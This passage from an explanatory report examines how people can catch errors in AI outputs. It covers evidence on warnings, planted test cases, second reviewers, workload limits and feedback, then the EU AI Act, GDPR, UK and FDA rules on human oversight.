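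Answering before seeing the AI's output adds little work where the reviewer examines every case anyway, as the German radiologists did before their safety net alerted them. It adds more in fraud review, where the merchant's analysts worked more slowly without the score.

### Warnings and nudges

Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on whether warnings make people check an AI's advice more carefully. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue showed more dark or light cells. An AI gave wrong advice on one kind of sample, which made up 10 of the 60 pictures. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

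| Experiment | What participants heard about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about errors | 29% | 19% |
| | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people online) | Nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people online) | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
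| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| | The same warning, but no AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, which repeated the second with new people, it made no clear difference while the AI was on. Both groups with AI help made at least eight times as many errors on these samples as people without AI help.

People told about an AI's errors did not differ significantly from people told about its accuracy, although Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the errors. In their third experiment, once the AI was off, unwarned people did clearly worse than people who had never had it, while warned people did not. They conclude that the warning kept people from repeating the AI's mistakes, but this is weak evidence because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ clearly from each other.

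The warning may have done little because people soon learned the same thing for themselves. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned participants said they had detected errors in the AI's advice. On average, those participants estimated that 19% of it was wrong, close to the true 17%, but knowing how often an AI fails doesn't show people which of its answers are wrong.

A warning about a particular case can help people catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. All the physicians had training in language models, at least 10 hours according to the registry entry, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. One group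 saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families.

The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points. If the new gain came entirely from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points per case.

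The researchers call the cues nudges, but the traffic light was also a second opinion, because it showed physicians which recommendations to distrust. The trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark figure, but the experiments on general warnings suggest that the light caused most of the combined effect.

The lights might be less useful in a clinic. Other models may easily recognise errors that a researcher has planted but miss those ChatGPT makes by itself, because they make the same mistakes. A larger share of red lights would also be false if errors were rarer. If the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones, 90% of red lights are justified when half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial. When only 2% are wrong, about 16% of red lights are justified.

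### Planted test cases

Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, a method called threat image projection. The software does this for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns immediately whether the software put it there. If it did, the screener examines the image again without the weapon; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to suggestions for radar operators and factory inspectors that Broadbent described in 1964.

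The planted weapons counter the prevalence effect by making weapons less rare, and they give screeners feedback that real smuggling almost never provides. They also show what share of planted weapons each screener finds. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested whether that share is a reliable and valid measure of a screener's performance. They analysed about 1.2 million planted weapons shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

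Screeners who found more of the planted weapons also found more of the real items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted ones, so someone who finds 90% of the planted weapons will probably miss more than 10% of real ones.

One reason is that some planted images look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on images that other screeners had rated for realism. About one in six images looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect was small. The researchers estimate that without such images, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8%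 of the planted weapons instead of 11.7%.

It is harder to show that planting weapons makes screeners better at finding real ones. Screeners found a growing share of the planted weapons over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the planted images.

The same method could work in radiology with fictional patients, according to *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* To measure the catch rate, a hospital would have to plant wrong AI outputs. It could take old mammograms that showed a cancer but got a low score from the AI, and mix them into the day's work with that score attached. A merchant could use past payments that its model had scored as safe but cardholders later reported as fraud. Both would also need cases where the AI was right, because a reviewer who rejected every output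 would catch every error. The software must intercept decisions on planted cases before anyone recalls a patient, blocks a card or sends police to a school.

The number of planted errors determines how precise the estimate is. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of them.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31–83% |
| 50 | 30 | 46–72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50–69% |
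| 400 | 240 | 55–65% |

Ten planted errors are too few to distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one, while 100 give an estimate of the catch rate within about 10 percentage points. If an analyst checks 100 cases a day and 2% of them are planted errors, collecting 100 takes 50 working days. A team of ten collects them in five days. An organisation can therefore follow a team's catch rate from week to week, but it needs months to judge an individual. Comparing two procedures takes nearly 400 planted errors under each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%.

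Airport data give similar numbers. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted weapons per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images per screener at the start of the study and 324 at the end, when most screeners were finding nearly all of the planted weapons and their scores hardly differed.

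Catch rates can also mislead if some reviewers object more readily than others. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure, called d′, that takes both kinds of mistake into account. For a person reviewing an AI's outputs, it is:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrong-override rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 20% of correct outputs has a d′ of 1.68, while one who catches 50% and wrongly overrides 5% has a d′ of 1.64. The two are about equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but the first catches more errors because they need less evidence to object. The second reviewer might therefore need only a clearer instruction about how much doubt justifies an override, rather than retraining.

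Planted errors measure only how well people catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. They also make errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert, so the measured catch rate may not hold if the planting stops. Screeners who see weapons only in planted images may assume that a bag is safe once they learn that the software planted nothing there. Frequent covert tests remind them that real threats occur.

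### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, just as a person checking an AI helps less when they share its mistakes. If two reviewers each catch 60 of 100 errors and their misses are unrelated, the second will catch 24 of the 40 that the first missed. If nobody could recognise 20 of the errors from the evidence on the screen, and the reviewers' misses are unrelated only for the other 80, the second will catch just 15 of those 40.

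Adding a second reviewer can also increase wrong overrides. If either reviewer can change an output, and each wrongly changes 3% of the correct ones, together they wrongly change almost 6%. If their judgements are independent, requiring both to agree before changing anything nearly eliminates wrong overrides but cuts the catch rate from 60% for one reviewer to 36%.

The best evidence comes from breast screening, although it concerns reading images rather than approving an AI's answers. Radiologists in the Swedish trial found more cancers with AI support, even though a second radiologist read only about a tenth of the examinations. This suggests a programme doesn't need a second person to review every case if an AI can choose the cases that most need one.

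An AI can also flag cases for an extra check after people have decided. AuntMinnieEurope's *Evaluation underlines value of breast AI as extra reader* describes a service that screened 3,746 women in six months, with two human readings of each examination. The AI then flagged 396 examinations that the readers had cleared, and a radiologist rechecked them. This added about one reading for every ten women.

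An organisation that must use two reviewers, as EU law requires for some biometric matches, can make them more independent by hiding the first decision from the second. It can also give them different evidence, such as a still image for one and video for the other.

### Limits on workload

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study in which the share of planted weapons found by screeners with a heavy workload began to fall after ten minutes, dropping by 2% and then falling faster as the shift went on. This supports some time limit on busy shifts, but not 20 minutes in particular. In English breast screening,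 by contrast, changing the order of the images to counter tiredness made no difference to the number of cancers found.

Limiting how many cases a reviewer checks may matter as much as limiting their hours. Suppose an analyst has six hours to check 300 outputs, 10% of which are wrong. If the analyst spends two minutes on each of 180 outputs and catches 60% of the errors among them, they find about 11. If they rush through all 300 and catch only 30%, they find 9. The analyst would do better still by checking the 180 most doubtful outputs.

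More time won't help reviewers who aren't allowed to disagree with the system. In a 2026 commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande and colleagues argue that clinicians need time, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Michigan's examiners would have lacked that authority under the review that the agency's consultants proposed.

### Feedback on outcomes

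Reviewers who learn which of their decisions were wrong can discover where the AI tends to fail. Berger and colleagues found that human–AI teams did better in experiments with feedback, but those experiments also differed in other ways.

Reviewers who get feedback on only a few ordinary cases may see none of the AI's errors and wrongly conclude that checking is unnecessary. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who learns the outcomes of 20 cases has a 36% chance of seeing no errors.

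Planted cases avoid this problem because the organisation chooses how many errors to include. They can also provide feedback that live work can't. If a fraud analyst declines an old payment that the shop had accepted without any later complaint, the software can immediately flag the decision as a probable mistake.

### Regular work without the AI

The colonoscopy study suggests that reviewers who always have the AI's help may lose the ability to recognise its errors. Gan and Gan collect evidence from aviation that practice protects unaided skill. In one study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a precision approach by hand than total flying experience. The study was observational, so pilots who had recently flown more may have flown better for other reasons.

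Employers need to encourage staff to practice working without automation and track how often they do. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

Doing some checks unaided can add little time. If the merchant's analysts checked 5 of every 100 payments without the score, and each took 28 seconds longer, they would spend a little over two extra minutes per 100 payments. Nobody has shown that 5% is enough to maintain their skills.

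The practice has to happen before the AI fails, because retraining takes time. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training starts to help only after four periods. If a period is a month, a team that just meets the required standard when the AI fails would fall to 73% of it by the fourth month. To avoid falling below the standard, the team would have to start about 37% above it.

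A team that has lost its skill can partly compensate by accepting more false alarms. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that had stopped practising detected 21.5% of errors when its checker failed, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Allowing a false-alarm rate of 20% raised detection to 50.6%.

Testing people without the AI also shows whether they improve on its performance. In another example from Gan and Gan, staff detect 50% of errors when working alone and 91% with an automated checker, with a 5% false alarm rate in both cases. By the same formula, the checker alone would detect about 80%. If a real test found that staff and checker together detected only 80%, the staff would be adding nothing, perhaps because they deferred to the checker.

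### Ranking the procedures

The procedures below are ranked by the strength of the evidence that they help people catch an AI's errors, not by how large the benefit might be. Better trials could change the order. An organisation that already plants errors can run such a trial by randomly assigning reviewers to different procedures, then comparing how many errors they catch and how often they wrongly override the AI.

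| Rank | Procedure | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted test cases | Four years of airport data, confirmed by covert tests, show that they measure detection; evidence that they improve it is weaker |
| 2 | Warnings about particular outputs | One randomised trial with doctors found a gain, but half of the AI's recommendations were wrong |
| 3 | A second reviewer for selected cases | Large screening trials support it, but they changed the AI's role at the same time |
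| 4 | Answering first | Experiments conflict, and forcing can increase wrong overrides |
| 5 | Regular work without the AI | Observational studies link practice to unaided skill, not to catching an AI's errors |
| 6 | Feedback on outcomes | The evidence compares experiments that differed in other ways |
| 7 | Limits on workload | Performance fell during busy shifts at airports, but that doesn't show which limit would help |
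| 8 | General warnings | A benefit in one experiment largely disappeared when the researchers repeated it |

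## What does the law require of human oversight?

The EU's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest and does not cover most fraud detection and gun detection. Data protection law in the EU and Britain already gives people rights when a computer makes an important decision about them without real human involvement. In the United States, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if doctors can check its advice for themselves. None of these laws sets a minimum catch rate.

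### What the overseer must be able to do

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14, in the European Commission's text, mainly concerns the provider. The provider must enable the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
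- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Laws rarely name a psychological tendency, but this duty is weak because general warnings don't reliably help people catch errors. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a provider should not be able to comply just by adding a warning to the manual if that warning has no effect. The courts have not yet decided what "effectively" requires.

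Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't generally require a human in the loop. A screening programme that let an AI clear low-risk mammograms could therefore argue that rechecking a random sample of them and being able to switch the system off is adequate oversight.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Michigan's consultants wanted examiners to get a manager's approval before rejecting a computer's fraud finding. Examiners who needed that approval would hardly have the authority that Article 26 requires.

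Deployers must also monitor the system and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer can go undetected for two years.

A separate duty to train staff has weakened. Since July 2026, organisations have had to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the stricter duty in Article 26 still applies to high-risk systems.

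### Two people for a biometric match

Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 14 requires a check before anyone acts on the output. It identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing a face on a station camera with a database of faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether a person is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate.

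Suppose each checker confirms 10% of false matches and 90% of true ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of the false matches and 81% of the true ones will get both confirmations. If the same resemblance fools both checkers, nearly 10% of the false matches could get both.

EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This could exempt many of the organisations most likely to use the systems it covers. Under Article 26, police who search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorisation within 48 hours from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They also can't take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match.

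### Which diagnoses, fraud checks and alerts are covered

The rules on oversight apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission has published draft guidelines with examples, but these are not exhaustive, and courts could disagree with them.

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
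| Reading medical images | Usually |
| Detecting card fraud | No |
| Flagging benefit claims for possible fraud | Yes |
| Detecting guns on camera | No, according to the Commission |
| Ranking emergency calls by urgency | Yes |

AI that reads medical images usually counts as a medical device. It is high-risk if the law on devices requires an outside body to assess it, and the law firm Taylor Wessing says this applies to the vast majority of AI devices.

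A proposed reform of the device rules would stop Article 14 from applying directly to medical devices, as the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht explains in *MDR moves to Section B of the AI Act*. The Commission could instead write similar requirements into technical specifications for devices. The European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The TÜV-Verband warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, though it represents German testing organisations, which would lose work if fewer products needed independent tests.

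Whether a fraud detection system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on who uses it. Annex III lists systems that judge whether people are creditworthy, but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. No other entry covers a shop's system for scoring card payments. Insurers don't get the same exception, and the law firm William Fry notes that a system for pricing life or health insurance stays high-risk even if it can also detect fraud.

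Public benefits have their own entry in the list of high-risk uses. One of the Commission's examples is a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and leaves the decision to a case handler. The system is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The Dutch childcare benefits model worked similarly, so an agency that introduced one like it would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

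But the Act covers only AI, and its preamble excludes systems that simply carry out rules written by people. A European version of Michigan's MiDAS, which followed the agency's own decision trees, might therefore fall outside the Act, even though a simple rule that nobody checks can harm as many people as a complicated model.

Most threat alerts are outside the high-risk rules. In *Law Enforcement*, another page of examples, the Commission excludes software that detects weapons, gunshots or unusual movements, because it doesn't identify or profile anyone. This reasoning fits the risk of surveillance better than the risk of a false alarm. Police pointed guns at Taki Allen after a false alarm from Omnilert's software, which hadn't identified him. A system that sent officers out by itself might be high-risk under another entry, on dispatching emergency services.

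According to the same page, the entry on policing does not cover most software that looks for money laundering in transaction patterns, unless the software also assesses people's personal characteristics. Annex III's entry on education covers the monitoring of students only during tests, so it would not apply to software that scans their messages. The Act excludes military systems such as the Patriot altogether.

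### When the rules start

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the EU's Official Journal in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The regulation's preamble attributes the change to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

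Many systems will have longer to comply. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A benefit agency could therefore install a fraud-flagging system in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied.

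The regulation also lets the Commission limit how Article 14 applies to AI in some products where other EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify when these limits apply.

### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, so the human check can come afterwards, as an appeal.

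An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every automated recommendation. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and said its clients made the decisions.

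The German court that referred the case saw a gap in her protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders give the score "a determining role" in granting credit, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The Court relied on the German court's account that lenders drew "strongly" on the scores, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. It left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

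How often staff depart from a score has become legally important. If loan officers approve only 5 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score may be determining their decisions, or they may have examined every file carefully and found the scores accurate. Giving them some files with scores known to be wrong would help show which is happening.

The ruling was about credit, and it isn't clear how far it extends to fraud scores. A company whose scores lead banks to close accounts might be in a similar position to SCHUFA. Declining a single card payment is less likely to count as a significant effect. The GDPR's preamble says laws may authorise automated decisions to monitor fraud and tax evasion, provided there are suitable safeguards.

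### What counts as meaningful involvement

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act permits more automated decisions than EU law does, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a significant automated decision must be able to learn about it, respond, contest it and get a person to intervene.

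The Act doesn't list what a reviewer must do, although ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. European data protection authorities adopted more specific guidelines in 2018. Under these, oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

HMRC's child benefit suspensions show why the evidence available to reviewers matters as much as their authority. In the first rollout, staff could have declined to suspend a family's benefit, but they had little information that would have given them a reason to. A legal test based only on their authority would have counted this as real oversight.

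### Advice that a doctor has time to check

In the United States, whether medical software is regulated as a device depends partly on whether a human can review its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records or published studies, and it must support a professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. AI that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it is a device even if radiologists check its results carefully.

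The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The FDA doesn't apply the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, because a doctor may not have time to review the reasons for the advice. Its examples of devices have included software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke. The FDA can require evidence that software classed as a device is safe and effective.

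The 2026 revision also relaxed the rule on software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. The 2022 version generally treated such software as a device, partly because of concern about automation bias. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against it when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The exemption depends on whether a doctor can review the reasons for the software's advice, and the maker doesn't have to show whether doctors actually do. It makes sense to demand more evidence about software when nobody has time to check it, but a doctor who can check won't necessarily do so. The physicians in Pakistan could have compared ChatGPT's advice with the case notes, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores.

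### Do these rules make systems safer?

A company can avoid some of the GDPR's limits by involving a person in the decision, and it can avoid some FDA regulation by making its software's advice reviewable. Both sets of rules therefore give companies a reason to add a human check, even if it catches few errors.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. In his view, requiring oversight therefore makes faulty systems seem legitimate without fixing them, and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm they cause.

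Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. Allegheny County's call screeners were less likely to follow the risk tool when its scores were wrong, and radiologists in Córdoba spared thousands of women an unnecessary recall. Both groups had their own evidence about each case. The claim fits Michigan's fraud investigators better, because they used the same decision trees and wage calculations as the computer.

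Some experimental evidence supports Green's point about legitimacy. In *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) asked people to rate descriptions of decisions made by algorithms. Participants considered the decisions more legitimate when a human was in the loop, even when significant errors were likely. The effect was greatest for important decisions, such as those about parole, policing and health care.

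These were reactions to short written scenarios, and people who had suffered from a wrong decision might have judged differently. People can also reasonably want a person involved for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone to complain to. But if a reviewer makes a system more acceptable without making it more accurate, public acceptance is poor evidence that the review works.

Oversight can also put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The blame for a failure falls on the person nearest to it, who may have had little control over it, and this protects the technology and its makers.

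In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Uber shared the fault with the driver because it relied on one person to watch a car that usually drove itself, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

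Investigators sometimes look at more than the operator's actions. The British inquiry into the Tornado's destruction examined how the Patriot classified aircraft and how the army had trained its crews, as well as the decision to fire.

### Proof before use, and responsibility for the design

Green proposes to keep human oversight, but a government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

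*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess requirements such as awareness of automation bias. An inspector can confirm in a few minutes that a system has a stop button and a training course, but someone has to observe reviewers at work to find out whether they correct the system's mistakes. An organisation could provide this evidence by planting known errors before launch and measuring what share of them reviewers catch and how often reviewers wrongly override the system.

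One objection is that a small clinic can't collect hundreds of planted errors, although a provider could run a test across many clinics. The result would also apply only to the arrangement tested. HMRC's pilot went fairly well, but HMRC then moved an important check to a later stage for the national rollout. An organisation would need to repeat at least part of the test after a change like that or a major software update.

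Another objection is that requiring strict proof of human oversight could keep out a system that works well by itself. It would be better to compare the AI and its human review together with the alternatives. An AI that makes very few errors would then need less review. The EU could still take this approach, because its delayed technical standards for high-risk systems could require providers to report how well reviewers performed in tests.

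The AI Act partly addresses Elish's criticism by placing its oversight duties on providers and deployers instead of individual reviewers. Breaches can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a deployer gives analysts ten seconds per case, a regulator could argue that the deployer has failed to provide the support Article 26 requires. But the Act doesn't protect reviewers from dismissal or doctors from malpractice claims.

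People harmed by faulty software may also be able to claim compensation from its maker, without proving negligence, under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive. Member states must apply the directive to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient injured because of a defective diagnostic tool could use it, but a family that lost only its benefits could not.
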